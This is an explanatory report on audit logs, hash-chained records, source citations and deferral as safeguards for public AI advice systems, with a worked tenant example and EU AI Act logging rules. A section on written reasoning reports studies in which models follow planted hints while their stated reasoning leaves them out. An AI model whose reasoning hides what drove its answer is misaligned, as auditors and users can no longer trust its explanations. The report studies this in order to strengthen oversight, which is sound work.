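# Audit Logs, Source Citations and Referral to Humans as Safeguards for AI Advice

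## What AI advice systems do and what the safeguards are for

An AI advice system takes a question in everyday language about health, law, money or public benefits and writes an answer in everyday language. Governments now run some of these systems. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the British government's official guidance, and in May 2026 its team began opening it to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that demand has been strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The United States launched a similar chatbot, America.gov, in September 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and answers questions about benefits and eligibility but cannot yet file an application, according to The News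 International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). People also ask general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT these kinds of questions.

Operators commonly attach three safeguards to AI advice systems. An audit log is a time-ordered record of each question, what the system did with it and what it returned. Source citations point the reader to the documents behind an answer. Deferral means the system withholds its own answer, either by giving none or by passing the question to a human. These safeguards serve quite different purposes, and people can easily credit one with a protection that only another provides.

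### What makes an answer advice

Much of what a chatbot writes has no real consequences. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) defines a statement as consequential if changing it from true to false would plausibly change what the user does, or how the user sees a risk, a deadline, a right or the need for professional help. For a tool open to the public, the test is whether a reasonable lay person might act differently because of the statement. Telling the reader that they have 30 days is consequential, while saying that deadlines vary and that the reader should check local rules usually is not. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the test for law, but it applies equally to other statements, such as those giving a drug dose or an income limit for a benefit.

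People who ask an AI for advice often cannot check the answer. *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) points out that AI errors can be hard to spot unless someone verifies the output independently. A lawyer can do that by looking up a cited case, but Taranukhin and Shwartz observe that people who represent themselves in court may treat the answer as the best legal guidance they can get. A tenant who could check the answer against the housing statute would have had little need to ask.

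Someone may also be held legally responsible for the harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a German ruling of 9 June 2026, in which the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had tied two Munich publishers to scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The case is only partly comparable because the publishers had not asked anyone for advice, but a provider of advice would be tempted to use the same defence.

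Providers tend to draw the line somewhere else, between information and advice. OpenAI (2025), in the October version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, instructed them to equip users with information on legal, medical and financial matters and to leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. One of its examples concerns a user who gets dizzy on standing up. An acceptable reply explains that a drop in blood pressure typically causes this and describes when to see a doctor. An unacceptable reply simply tells the user that they have the condition. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision of the Model Spec in August 2026, with a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.)

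The distinction between information and advice is useful, since a diagnosis makes a stronger claim than an explanation, but it doesn't determine how people use an answer. Think Digital Partners reports that GOV.UK Chat is not meant to provide personalised advice, while *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, promises "quick, personalised answers". Perhaps an answer can be personalised without being advice, but a person deciding whether to claim a benefit is unlikely to notice the difference and will act on either. The context is advisory, whatever label the provider puts on the output, because the person will act on it, often cannot check it, and may have a claim against someone afterwards.

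### From question to log entry

An AI advice system uses a language model to write its answers. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It produces text on almost any subject that is equally fluent whether true or false, and most of the system's other components exist for this reason.

A tenant writes that the landlord will not repair the heating and asks how many days there are to file a claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz use this question as a test case, and it is difficult because it doesn't say where the tenant lives. This section uses GOV.UK Chat to show the steps a system follows to answer a question, because DSIT has published a description of them. Other systems change the order or leave some steps out.

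Before the system answers a question, a filter searches it for strings that look like a phone number, an email address or a card number. If it finds one, the system rejects the question and tells the user. Otherwise, a language model sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that published guidance can answer. The type determines the kind of response.

The next step is retrieval, the search for documents that bear on the question. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) traces the combination of retrieval with a language model, known as retrieval-augmented generation, to work at Meta in 2020. The operator first cuts its documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the tenant's question in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers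 are closest. GOV.UK, for example, has more than 700,000 pages. The GOV.UK Chat team filters out documents likely to contain personal data or otherwise unsuited to a chatbot, then cuts the remaining pages, about 100,000, into roughly 700,000 passages. Searching by meaning works well when a tenant writes "heat" and the guidance uses "heating and hot water". It can also return a passage that is close in subject but wrong for the case, such as a 30-day rule from another jurisdiction.

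The program gives the model the question and the passages, with an instruction to base the answer on those passages alone, and the model writes a draft. Retrieval has an advantage over the model's memory because the operator chooses the documents and can update them and link to them. But the model may still add a sentence from its training, or join two passages into a claim that neither contains. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) defines a hallucination as false information that an AI tool provides with confidence. The summaries in the Munich case fit this definition because, by Heaton's account, they drew connections that appeared in none of the sources Google cited. Even without a hallucination, a draft can be wrong, for example if the model accurately copies the 30-day rule from a page that does not apply to this tenant.

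The draft then goes through checks. In GOV.UK Chat, another language model reviews it for tone, quality and any advice it contains, and the user sees the draft only if it passes. An operator can also compute a confidence score, a number meant to rank or estimate how likely the draft is to be correct, and have the system defer when the score falls below a set threshold. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that no application of this kind is completely foolproof. The reviewing model can also make mistakes.

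After the checks the system does one of four things: it answers, asks back, abstains or refers.

If the system answers, the draft goes to the tenant, usually with links. If it asks a question instead, it requests the missing facts, which here are the tenant's location and the date on which the tenant gave notice of the problem. A system that answers immediately can misread what the user needs, as Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* explains from work on a government chatbot. Asking also takes time and patience, and in its 2025 rules OpenAI told its models to weigh this against the consequences of a wrong assumption. The system should abstain when no further fact from the tenant would help, because the documents do not cover the point or the system cannot tell which rule applies. Referral passes the question to a human, say a housing adviser, or tells the tenant to consult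 one. Both count as referral, but being transferred to an adviser is very different for the tenant from being told to find one.

Real replies often mix these. Taranukhin and Shwartz distinguish six acts (answer, narrow, ask, warn, abstain, and correct a false premise) and allow several in one reply. They wrote three possible replies to the heating question. One states a general 30-day deadline that isn't tied to any jurisdiction. Another declines to give any legal advice on housing, which avoids a false deadline but also withholds safe guidance about the process. The reply they favour gives no deadline but is still of some use. It explains that the deadline depends on the place, the lease, the notice date and the forum, offers to go through the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks for the location and the date. GOV.UK Chat similarly gives "partial" answers where the guidance does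 not supply a complete one.

The log entry is completed last, although the system writes parts of it along the way. GOV.UK Chat saves the question before it starts on the answer, saves the answer afterwards, and keeps both for 12 months with details of the individual model responses. According to DSIT, the database receives only questions that have passed the personal-data check. This is a sensible rule for privacy, but it means the log doesn't include every question people asked.

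### Abstention and refusal

A tenant who reads "I cannot tell you the deadline" can't tell whether the assistant has refused or abstained. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. A model refuses when a safety policy forbids the answer, even if it could give one. It abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, because evidence is missing, the question is underspecified or its premise is false. The paper considers refusals of harmful requests, but the distinction applies to any policy. If an operator forbids an assistant to state legal deadlines, the assistant will refuse the heating question even when it has the correct statute. Without that rule, it will abstain if it has no relevant document.

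The literature uses "abstention" and "refusal" inconsistently. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and counts refusals over potential harm as one form of it. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes a prompt that has a legal assistant write a "refusal" when the retrieved documents do not contain enough information, which would be an abstention under Lim and colleagues' distinction.

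Abstention and refusal need separate terms because they have different remedies. A better document collection, or one more fact from the tenant, can turn an abstention into an answer, but a refusal ends only when the operator changes the policy. Confusing the two also distorts measurement. A system that refuses every question about deadlines will give few wrong deadlines, and an observer who counts those refusals as abstentions will wrongly conclude that the system is good at detecting questions it cannot answer correctly. Deferral therefore includes abstention and referral, but not refusal.

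### Three jobs for a safeguard

A safeguard can prevent a bad answer from reaching the user, let the user catch the error before acting on it, or, after the user has acted, let others reconstruct what happened.

Deferral is meant for prevention and is the only one of the three safeguards that operates before the tenant reads anything. Because it does not require people to check an answer, it protects those who cannot. Its weakness is that the system has to identify its own doubtful drafts.

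Citations let the reader catch an error, but they also leave the checking to the reader. Under the heading "Human review", DSIT's record describes the user, who sees which pages informed the answer and is encouraged to verify the information there. The human reviewer is therefore the person who asked the question. This may be good enough for a tax term that anyone can find on the linked page. For the heating question, the tenant would have to notice that a genuine rule from a genuine page applies somewhere else.

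An audit log helps investigators reconstruct how a system came to give a particular piece of advice. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings were active, and who had approved them. In many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. A good log brings it together and, if it is tamper-evident, lets an investigator detect later changes to its entries. The log doesn't help the customer when they ask the question, but it can later serve as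 evidence for a complaint or a correction.

The safeguards' functions partly overlap. If a log records which version of each document an answer relied on, investigators as well as readers can use the citations. Staff who read the logs can fix a fault before it affects the next tenant, and the GOV.UK Chat team reads its logs for this purpose. But the fix does not help a tenant who has already acted on the wrong deadline.

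### A constructed example

Suppose that a housing-advice assistant drafts answers to 1,000 questions a day, and that 80 of those drafts are wrong, meaning that each contains at least one consequential statement that is false for the tenant who asked. These figures are invented for illustration and do not estimate any real system's error rate.

With no safeguards, 80 tenants a day receive a wrong answer, or 2,400 in a 30-day month. The operator cannot withhold these answers because nobody at the service knows which ones are wrong. Deferring on every question would stop all 80 but also deprive 920 tenants of a correct answer. Attaching links to every answer helps those among the 80 who open the page and recognise that it does not fit their case. A complete log holds 1,000 entries by evening, but nothing in it marks the 80 as wrong until a tenant complains or an expert reviews a sample.

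Suppose one of the 80 misses a filing date. The draft answer to her question scored above the threshold, so the system answered her instead of referring her to a person. The answer linked to a real page, which she did not open. The log entry is intact. All three safeguards worked as the operator intended, but she still lost her claim. What did each safeguard guarantee, to whom, and on what assumptions?

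## Audit logs: what they record and what they can prove

Three months after missing her filing date, the tenant complains to the operator of the housing-advice assistant. She remembers reading "30 days". The operator has changed the assistant several times since then, so its staff cannot find out what it told her by asking it again. Her complaint depends on what the system recorded in its audit log that evening, and on how far anyone outside the operator can trust that record.

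### The fields behind one answer

An investigator needs ten fields to reconstruct a single answer. The table gives them with invented values for the tenant's question.

| Field | Entry for the tenant's question | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Full text, with no location in it | Whether she supplied the facts on which the answer depends |
| Time | 14 October, 19:42:07 | Which law and which software were current |
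| Model and prompt version | Model build 12, prompt 31, sampling settings | Whether a recent change explains the error |
| Document index version | Index 118 | Whether the right page was available to the search at all |
| Passages retrieved | Four passages, with their text and rank | Whether the model had the right rule in front of it |
| Confidence score | 0.91 | How reliable the system rated its draft |
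| Threshold in force | 0.80 | Whether the system followed its own rule for deferring |
| Route taken | Answered | Whether it answered, asked back, abstained or referred |
| Reviewer | None | Whether a person approved the answer, and who |
| Final text | Full text, with the link | What the tenant actually received |

The fields are most useful in combination. Here the question contains no location, the top passage comes from another jurisdiction, and the score cleared the threshold. An investigator can conclude that the search found a genuine rule for the wrong place and that nothing made the assistant ask where she lived. With the final text alone, the same investigator would know that the deadline was wrong and could only guess at the reason. The threshold needs its own field because operators change it, and a score of 0.91 means little to someone who doesn't know what the cut-off was that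 day. (The same records let an operator re-check the threshold later.)

Ojewale and colleagues' hypothetical mortgage assistant shows why investigators need such records. In the scenario, a bank fine-tunes a purchased model on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies, connects it to a product catalogue for current rates and eligibility rules, and releases it to some of its web and mobile customers. Months later, a loan officer passes on the complaint about the unsuitable mortgage. Suppose the investigators have only the customer's account and the assistant as it runs today. The catalogue may have held an outdated eligibility rule that day, or an engineer may have changed the prompt the week before. An emergency fix may have gone live without approval, or the customer may have been outside the group approved to use the assistant. Each explanation calls for a different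 remedy, but the investigators can't tell from today's system which one is correct.

Checking the index version and the retrieved passages would test the catalogue explanation, and checking the prompt version would test the one about the engineer. The remaining explanations concern people's decisions, which a record of a single answer does not contain. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want the log of technical events to also include approvals, waivers and attestations, each with its owner, its rationale and the users or places it covers. A deployment identifier in each answer's log entry then links it to the approval under which the system was running.

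Deciding how much of the text to keep is harder. In the small software library that Ojewale and colleagues built to test their design, the component for live systems records a fingerprint of each request and response, the response time, and optionally a short preview. The bank can use the fingerprint to confirm that a customer's copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the wording from it. Disputes over advice are usually about the wording, so the operator has to store it somewhere, even if not in the log.

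### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

The fingerprint is a hash. A hash function turns text of any length into a short number, in such a way that a small change to the text gives a completely different number and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same one. Engineers make a log tamper-evident by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes a system that does this with the common function SHA-256:

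*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry written in a fixed format, *h*ᵢ is its hash, the double bar joins the two pieces of text, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

A toy hash function simple enough to work by hand shows the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 17, adds a number that stands for the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The starting hash is 100.

| Entry | Content | Number | Hash |
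|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tenant's question | 412 | 17 × 100 + 412 = 2,112, giving 112 |
| 2 | The answer, "30 days" | 230 | 17 × 112 + 230 = 2,134, giving 134 |
| 3 | The next user's question | 655 | 17 × 134 + 655 = 2,933, giving 933 |

Suppose that after the complaint an employee replaces "30 days" in entry 2 with "the deadline depends on where you live", which changes the entry's number to 214. The hash of entry 2 should now be 118, but the log still has 134. If the employee corrects that hash, the hash of entry 3 should become 661, but the log still has 933. The edit shows unless the employee recalculates every later hash.

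An employee with control of the whole file can do that, and software does it in moments. The forged chain of 112, 118 and 661 passes every check. A digital signature makes this harder, because an outsider who alters the file can't sign the new version without the secret key. But the operator normally holds the key to its own log, so it can sign the forged chain too.

The remedy is to give some of the hashes to an outside party. If that party received the value 933 and the number of entries on the evening of 14 October, the operator can no longer present a chain whose third hash is 661. The deposited value is called a checkpoint. Shaw's system makes its checkpoints from a Merkle tree, in which the program hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. For a day of 1,000 entries, an auditor can use about ten hashes to verify that the tenant's entry belongs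 to the day's checkpoint, without seeing the other 999 entries.

The newest entries in a log are unprotected until the next checkpoint covers them. In the chains that Shaw exported, up to several hundred events at a time had no checkpoint. A housing assistant that deposits one checkpoint value each midnight leaves up to a day's answers unprotected.

A chain with no outside checkpoint is also weakest at its end. If someone deletes entry 3 from the example, the remaining hashes, 112 and 134, still verify. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it. That is true of alterations if the auditor can trust the final hash, but true of truncation only if the auditor knows from another source, such as an outside checkpoint, how long the chain should be. Their design allows for external anchoring, but as an addition that strengthens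 the basic log.

### Why integrity is not completeness

Checkpoints protect only what the operator put into the log, so they do nothing about an answer that was never logged. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no amount of signing can solve this problem.

Zhao examines claims that organisations make about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions such as sending emails. Zhao calls such a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our assistant gives safe deadlines" specifies none of these. A housing operator could instead claim that in October its assistant stated a filing deadline only after the user had given a location, as version 3 of its policy requires. An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the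 claim.

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one answer in the period broke the policy.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every answer in the period, and each answer conforms.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

The same October log could result from two different cases. In the first, the assistant gave 31,000 answers, all of which conformed and were logged. In the second, it also gave one more answer, which stated a deadline to someone who had given no location and was never logged. Every hash, signature and checkpoint verifies in both cases, because the missing answer changed none of them. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be false in the second case and "contradicted" would be false in the first, so the only sound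 verdict is "undecidable".

A claim that the policy was followed is therefore much easier to refute than to support. One authentic entry showing a violation is enough to refute it, even if other entries are missing. If the violation is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must also be complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs a second record, written by someone the operator does not control, that would have shown any answer missing from the first.

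Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues approvals has a complete log with no approval in it, so the email contradicts the claim. For another, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the hour in question. Zhao counts this email as undecidable, because an approval missing from the surviving records may still have existed. In a further example, the agent's log has a valid signature but lists only three emails, while the mail gateway lists four.

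Zhao's proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and that the audited party may leave things out but never records an action it did not take. The latter assumption is doubtful for advice, because an operator facing a complaint has more reason to invent a warning that the user never saw than to delete the whole exchange. Dropping the assumption strengthens the case for a second record, since the operator's own log cannot expose invented entries either. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, *Hearsay* (2026), who made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

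### Recording before answering

Entries also go missing by accident. For example, when a database crashes or a disk fills up, the last few seconds of the log can be lost. Shaw measured how often this happens in a system built to prevent it.

The system decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as a refund. It writes each decision to the hash chain and replies only after the database confirms that the entry is on disk. If it cannot write the entry, it returns an error instead of a decision. Shaw tested the system in 70 runs of 75 seconds each, at 30 requests a second, for a total of 155,946 requests. Five runs had no faults and served as a comparison. In the other 65, Shaw caused a fault partway through. These runs covered 13 kinds of fault, including a killed database, a broken network connection and full storage, with five runs for each. The program that sent the requests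 kept a list of the replies it received, and a checker compared this list with the chain.

The clients received 125,112 decisions, and each was in the chain exactly once. For comparison, Shaw then weakened the system by letting the database confirm an entry before it had reached the disk, and killed the database in five runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received were missing afterwards, at least one in every run. The missing entries were the newest, so all five chains were shorter but still verified, and an auditor with only the chain would have found nothing wrong.

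The result for the full system is encouraging but less certain than one would expect from the number of requests, because losses happen in the fraction of a second around a fault. The relevant sample for most kinds of fault is therefore five events. At the usual 95% confidence level, five trials without a loss are compatible with a loss rate as high as 45%. Shaw makes the same point about the sample, and adds that everything ran on one laptop, that no test cut the power, and that the same person wrote the system and the checker. The order of the steps is a better reason for confidence, because if the reply does not exist until the entry is on disk, a crash cannot destroy the entry and leave the reply.

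A crash can also leave a decision in the chain that never reached the client. In 287 cases the client had received no answer, and in one more it had received an error. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, reached the client more than two seconds after the request, by which time the standard client software would have stopped waiting. Shaw concludes that the chain lists decisions and that an auditor cannot infer from an entry that the action took place.

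At low load, writing the log entry first took about 45% of the server's time for each decision, and one customer's chain could sustain around 58 decisions a second before delays grew. This overhead matters for agents that act constantly but hardly affects the housing assistant, whose 1,000 questions a day would occupy such a chain for about 17 seconds.

### From actions to answers

Zhao and Shaw both write about agents' actions, but most of what they establish also applies to answers. A chain of answers can lose its newest entries, as a chain of refunds can, and an operator can omit an embarrassing answer as easily as an embarrassing email. The order of steps also applies, because the assistant can save the final text before it displays anything.

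An operator then has to choose what happens when the save fails. Shaw's system has a strict setting, which blocks the action, and a permissive one, which lets it run and has the client software store a marker noting that it ran without a recorded decision. The permissive setting is the default, but Shaw recommends the strict one for any role whose rules the system is supposed to enforce. For advice the choice is less clear. A refund can wait an hour, but a tenant with a court date tomorrow may be better off with an unrecorded answer than with an error message, if the answer is right. A sensible compromise would be to keep showing general guidance during an outage, with a marker, and to withhold deadlines and amounts until the log works again.

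A second writer is harder to find for advice than for email, which passes through a mail gateway that keeps its own log. An answer shown on a screen leaves no record elsewhere unless someone arranges for one. The operator could have its hosting company count and fingerprint the replies that leave the server. It could also send every user a copy of the answer with its entry number and hash. That copy would serve the same purpose as the list that Shaw's test program kept. With her copy, the tenant can prove that the log omits her answer or contains a warning that her copy lacks. But the copies protect only the users who keep them, and they cannot support a claim about all 31,000 answers.

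The reviewer field has a similar problem. If the assistant's own software writes "approved by adviser 12", the entry is only the operator's claim, much like the chat confirmation in Zhao's example. A record in the advisers' separate case system would be better evidence that someone approved this particular text. Neither record would show whether the adviser read the text carefully, which matters for the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires.

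Shaw's caution about executions also applies here. A log entry showing that an answer was sent does not prove that the tenant read it, because she may have closed the page while the system was still writing.

### Replaying an answer

An investigator who has all ten fields may want to ask the system the question again. This works less well than it does for ordinary software, partly because language models usually generate text with some randomness. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce "30 days" on one run and a request for the tenant's location on the next.

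If the assistant gives the wrong deadline in one run out of ten, a single replay will look fine 90% of the time. Ten replays give a 65% chance of seeing the error at least once, and 29 give a 95% chance. An operator who rejects a complaint because one replay gave a good answer therefore has almost no evidence against it. Setting the program to take the most probable word every time removes most of the variation but not always all of it, because tiny rounding differences can depend on what else the servers are processing, and one changed word can change the rest of the answer. A replay with that setting also tests a different configuration from the one the tenant used.

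Replay may be impossible because the model no longer exists. Companies that sell access to models retire old versions, and Ojewale and colleagues note that providers may patch or retrain a model while a customer is using it. An operator can archive a model if it runs its own copy. If it rents the model, it can record the version identifier, but that won't help much with replay once the provider has switched that version off.

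The documents change as well. If the guidance page has been rewritten since October, a new search will return the new text, and the replay will give the model different input from the original. The operator can avoid this by archiving each version of the index or, more cheaply, by storing the text of the retrieved passages in the entry, not just links to them.

When the old index survives, an investigator can usually repeat the search step and get the same passages, because the comparison of numbers involves little chance. The writing step can produce different text each time, but replaying it many times with the stored passages can show how often the model makes this mistake. An operator needs that rate to decide whether to warn other tenants. To find out what this tenant received, the investigator would need to check the stored final text.

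### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an operator can store it in the log. Ojewale and colleagues warn that an audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. The warning also applies to the stored reasoning, which is itself text the model produced. A line such as "the user is probably in the capital, where the limit is 30 days" looks like the explanation that the other fields lack, but it doesn't prove that this assumption led to the answer.

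Researchers have tested whether this text reveals what drove the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used prompts in which the right option in every worked example was "(A)". The models shifted towards "(A)" on new questions and gave plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) reported a similar test on models trained to reason at length. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently made the difference. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

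Newer models have replaced both, and the rates for a current system may be quite different. The experiments also used hints planted in exam questions, which are unlike a tenant's question about heating. Still, they show that an influence can matter without appearing in the reasoning. Stored reasoning is therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that a system has none. A false assumption in the text about where the tenant lives gives the investigator a good lead. But if a bank's assistant gives worse terms to people with certain names, the bank can't prove that the names played no part by pointing out that the reasoning never mentions them.

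A better way to test a suspected cause is to change it and see whether the answer changes. The investigator can add the tenant's location to the question, or remove the passage about the 30-day rule, and run each version many times. If the answers stop mentioning the deadline when the passage is removed, the passage was probably responsible. This is a form of replay, so it works only if the model is still available and the log contains the passages.

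### Privacy and retention

A log that can do all this also records people's debts, illnesses and disputes with landlords. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible, preferring metadata to the text of an exchange, and recording who reads the log. They also warn that a log kept for accountability can be used to monitor workers or users.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks every hash after it, so operators usually keep the question and answer in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain. They can then delete the text on request without breaking the chain. Each hash should cover a random number as well as the text. Otherwise, someone who suspects that a short entry contained, for example, an account number can hash every possible number until one matches. Once the operator has deleted both the text and the random number, the entry proves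 only that an exchange took place.

How long an operator keeps logs should depend on how long harm takes to surface. In the mortgage scenario, the complaint arrived months after the conversation. A tenant may discover that she missed a deadline only when a court rejects her claim, and she could not use a log that the operator had deleted after 30 days.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

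Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems the law specifies no fields, so operators have to work out for themselves that they need, for example, the index version. A European standard may eventually help. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has a section for each of the Article's purposes, but Zhao found it still awaiting approval at the end of September 2026. Article 12 also does not mention hash chains or an independent second record.

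Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Providers are the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, according to the Official Journal text reproduced by DATUREX. Article 26(6), reprinted by activeMind.legal, sets the same six-month minimum for logs controlled by deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. A bank that rents its assistant from a software company should settle by contract which of them keeps the passages and the final text, since each could otherwise claim that the other was responsible.

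All this depends on whether an advice system is high-risk, and many are not. A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. It is also high-risk under Article 6(2) if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret that list, including the entry most relevant to advice, which covers essential services and benefits.

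For public benefits, the entry covers systems that public authorities use, or have others use on their behalf, to evaluate whether a person is eligible or to grant or deny the benefit. An assistant that explains the rules to anyone who asks does not seem to fit this description, but one that takes a claimant's income and rent and gives the authority's assessment of the claim comes much closer. In its examples, the European Commission excludes from the category a system that only tells people which office will assess an application. It includes a chatbot that answers a case handler's factual questions, but exempts it under a filter for uses that pose no significant risk.

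In finance, Annex III lists systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the draft guidelines define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or meet credit obligations. Ojewale and colleagues' mortgage assistant estimates affordability, which seems to be part of that assessment, even though human loan officers make the final decision. A bank that wants to stay outside the category would be safer limiting its assistant to explaining products.

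Health advice can be high-risk by either route. Annex III covers the triage of emergency patients and the classification of emergency calls. Software with a medical purpose can also be a medical device, which is high-risk under Annex I if the law on devices requires an outside assessment. Legal advice is mostly not high-risk. The entry on justice covers systems that help judicial authorities research and apply the law, or that serve a similar purpose in alternative dispute resolution. The housing assistant advises tenants, so it is probably not high-risk, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 would then not require it to keep a log, though it may keep one for other reasons. The classification depends on the purpose that the provider declares, and Barnes & Thornburg point out that providers are responsible for describing it clearly.

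None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the substantive obligations as otherwise unchanged.

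The Act applies to systems already on the market before the relevant date only once their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption is easier to apply to a machine than to an advice assistant whose operator replaces the model every few months. A new model might well count as a significant design change, and an operator who wants to argue otherwise will need a record of which versions ran and when.

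## How an answer is tied to its sources and how the tie is checked

The tenant lost her claim because of an answer that linked to a real page. A reader will take such a link to mean that the sentence "you have 30 days" follows from the cited passage (citation support) and that the model used that passage to produce the sentence (citation faithfulness). Software can check support, with some errors, by comparing the sentence with the passage. Faithfulness is much harder to check, because a model can write the same sentence with the same link whether it took the rule from the page or from its training.

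### Three ways to attach a citation

Most often, the model cites its sources as it writes. The program labels the retrieved passages and instructs the model to end each sentence with the labels of the passages it is based on. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found citations in the running text in 62% of them.

A system can also write the answer first and then match each sentence to a passage. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tried this with an early version of ChatGPT. The model answered from memory, and a program then cited the closest of 100 retrieved passages for each sentence. On one set of factual questions, these answers were nearly as accurate as those written when the model was given passages, but their citations supported only 27% of the sentences,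 compared with 74% for the others. Many correct sentences didn't resemble any of the passages.

Later matching methods do better. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of citing while writing with four methods of matching sources afterwards. It recommends matching afterwards for most high-stakes uses because this finds more of the relevant sources. On a fact-checking dataset, matching afterwards found 74% of them, against 27% for citing while writing, but citing while writing scored higher on correctness (94% against 75%). *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found the opposite trade-off with a small add-on model that attached citations to another model's finished answers. Its citations were more precise than the larger model's own but supported fewer sentences. The timing of the citation therefore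 doesn't determine which way the trade-off goes. Retrieval seems to matter more. When Saxena and colleagues added it to citing while writing, correctness on the fact-checking dataset rose from 27% to 77%.

A third method is to select the evidence first and write the answer from it. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses three stages to combine this with an ordinary first draft.

In stage one, the model receives the question and the five best passages and drafts an answer with citations. A program splits the draft into sentences and passes each one to an entailment model, which decides whether one text follows from another:

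supᵢ = φ(passages cited for *s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the *i*-th sentence, and φ is 1 if the sentence follows from its cited passages taken together and 0 otherwise. VeriCite deletes every sentence that scores 0.

In stage two, the model classifies each passage separately as helpful or unhelpful for the question. If a passage is helpful, the model answers the question from that passage alone. The entailment model checks each sentence of this short answer against the passage. The program then attaches the passage's label to the sentences that pass, so the model cannot pick the wrong label.

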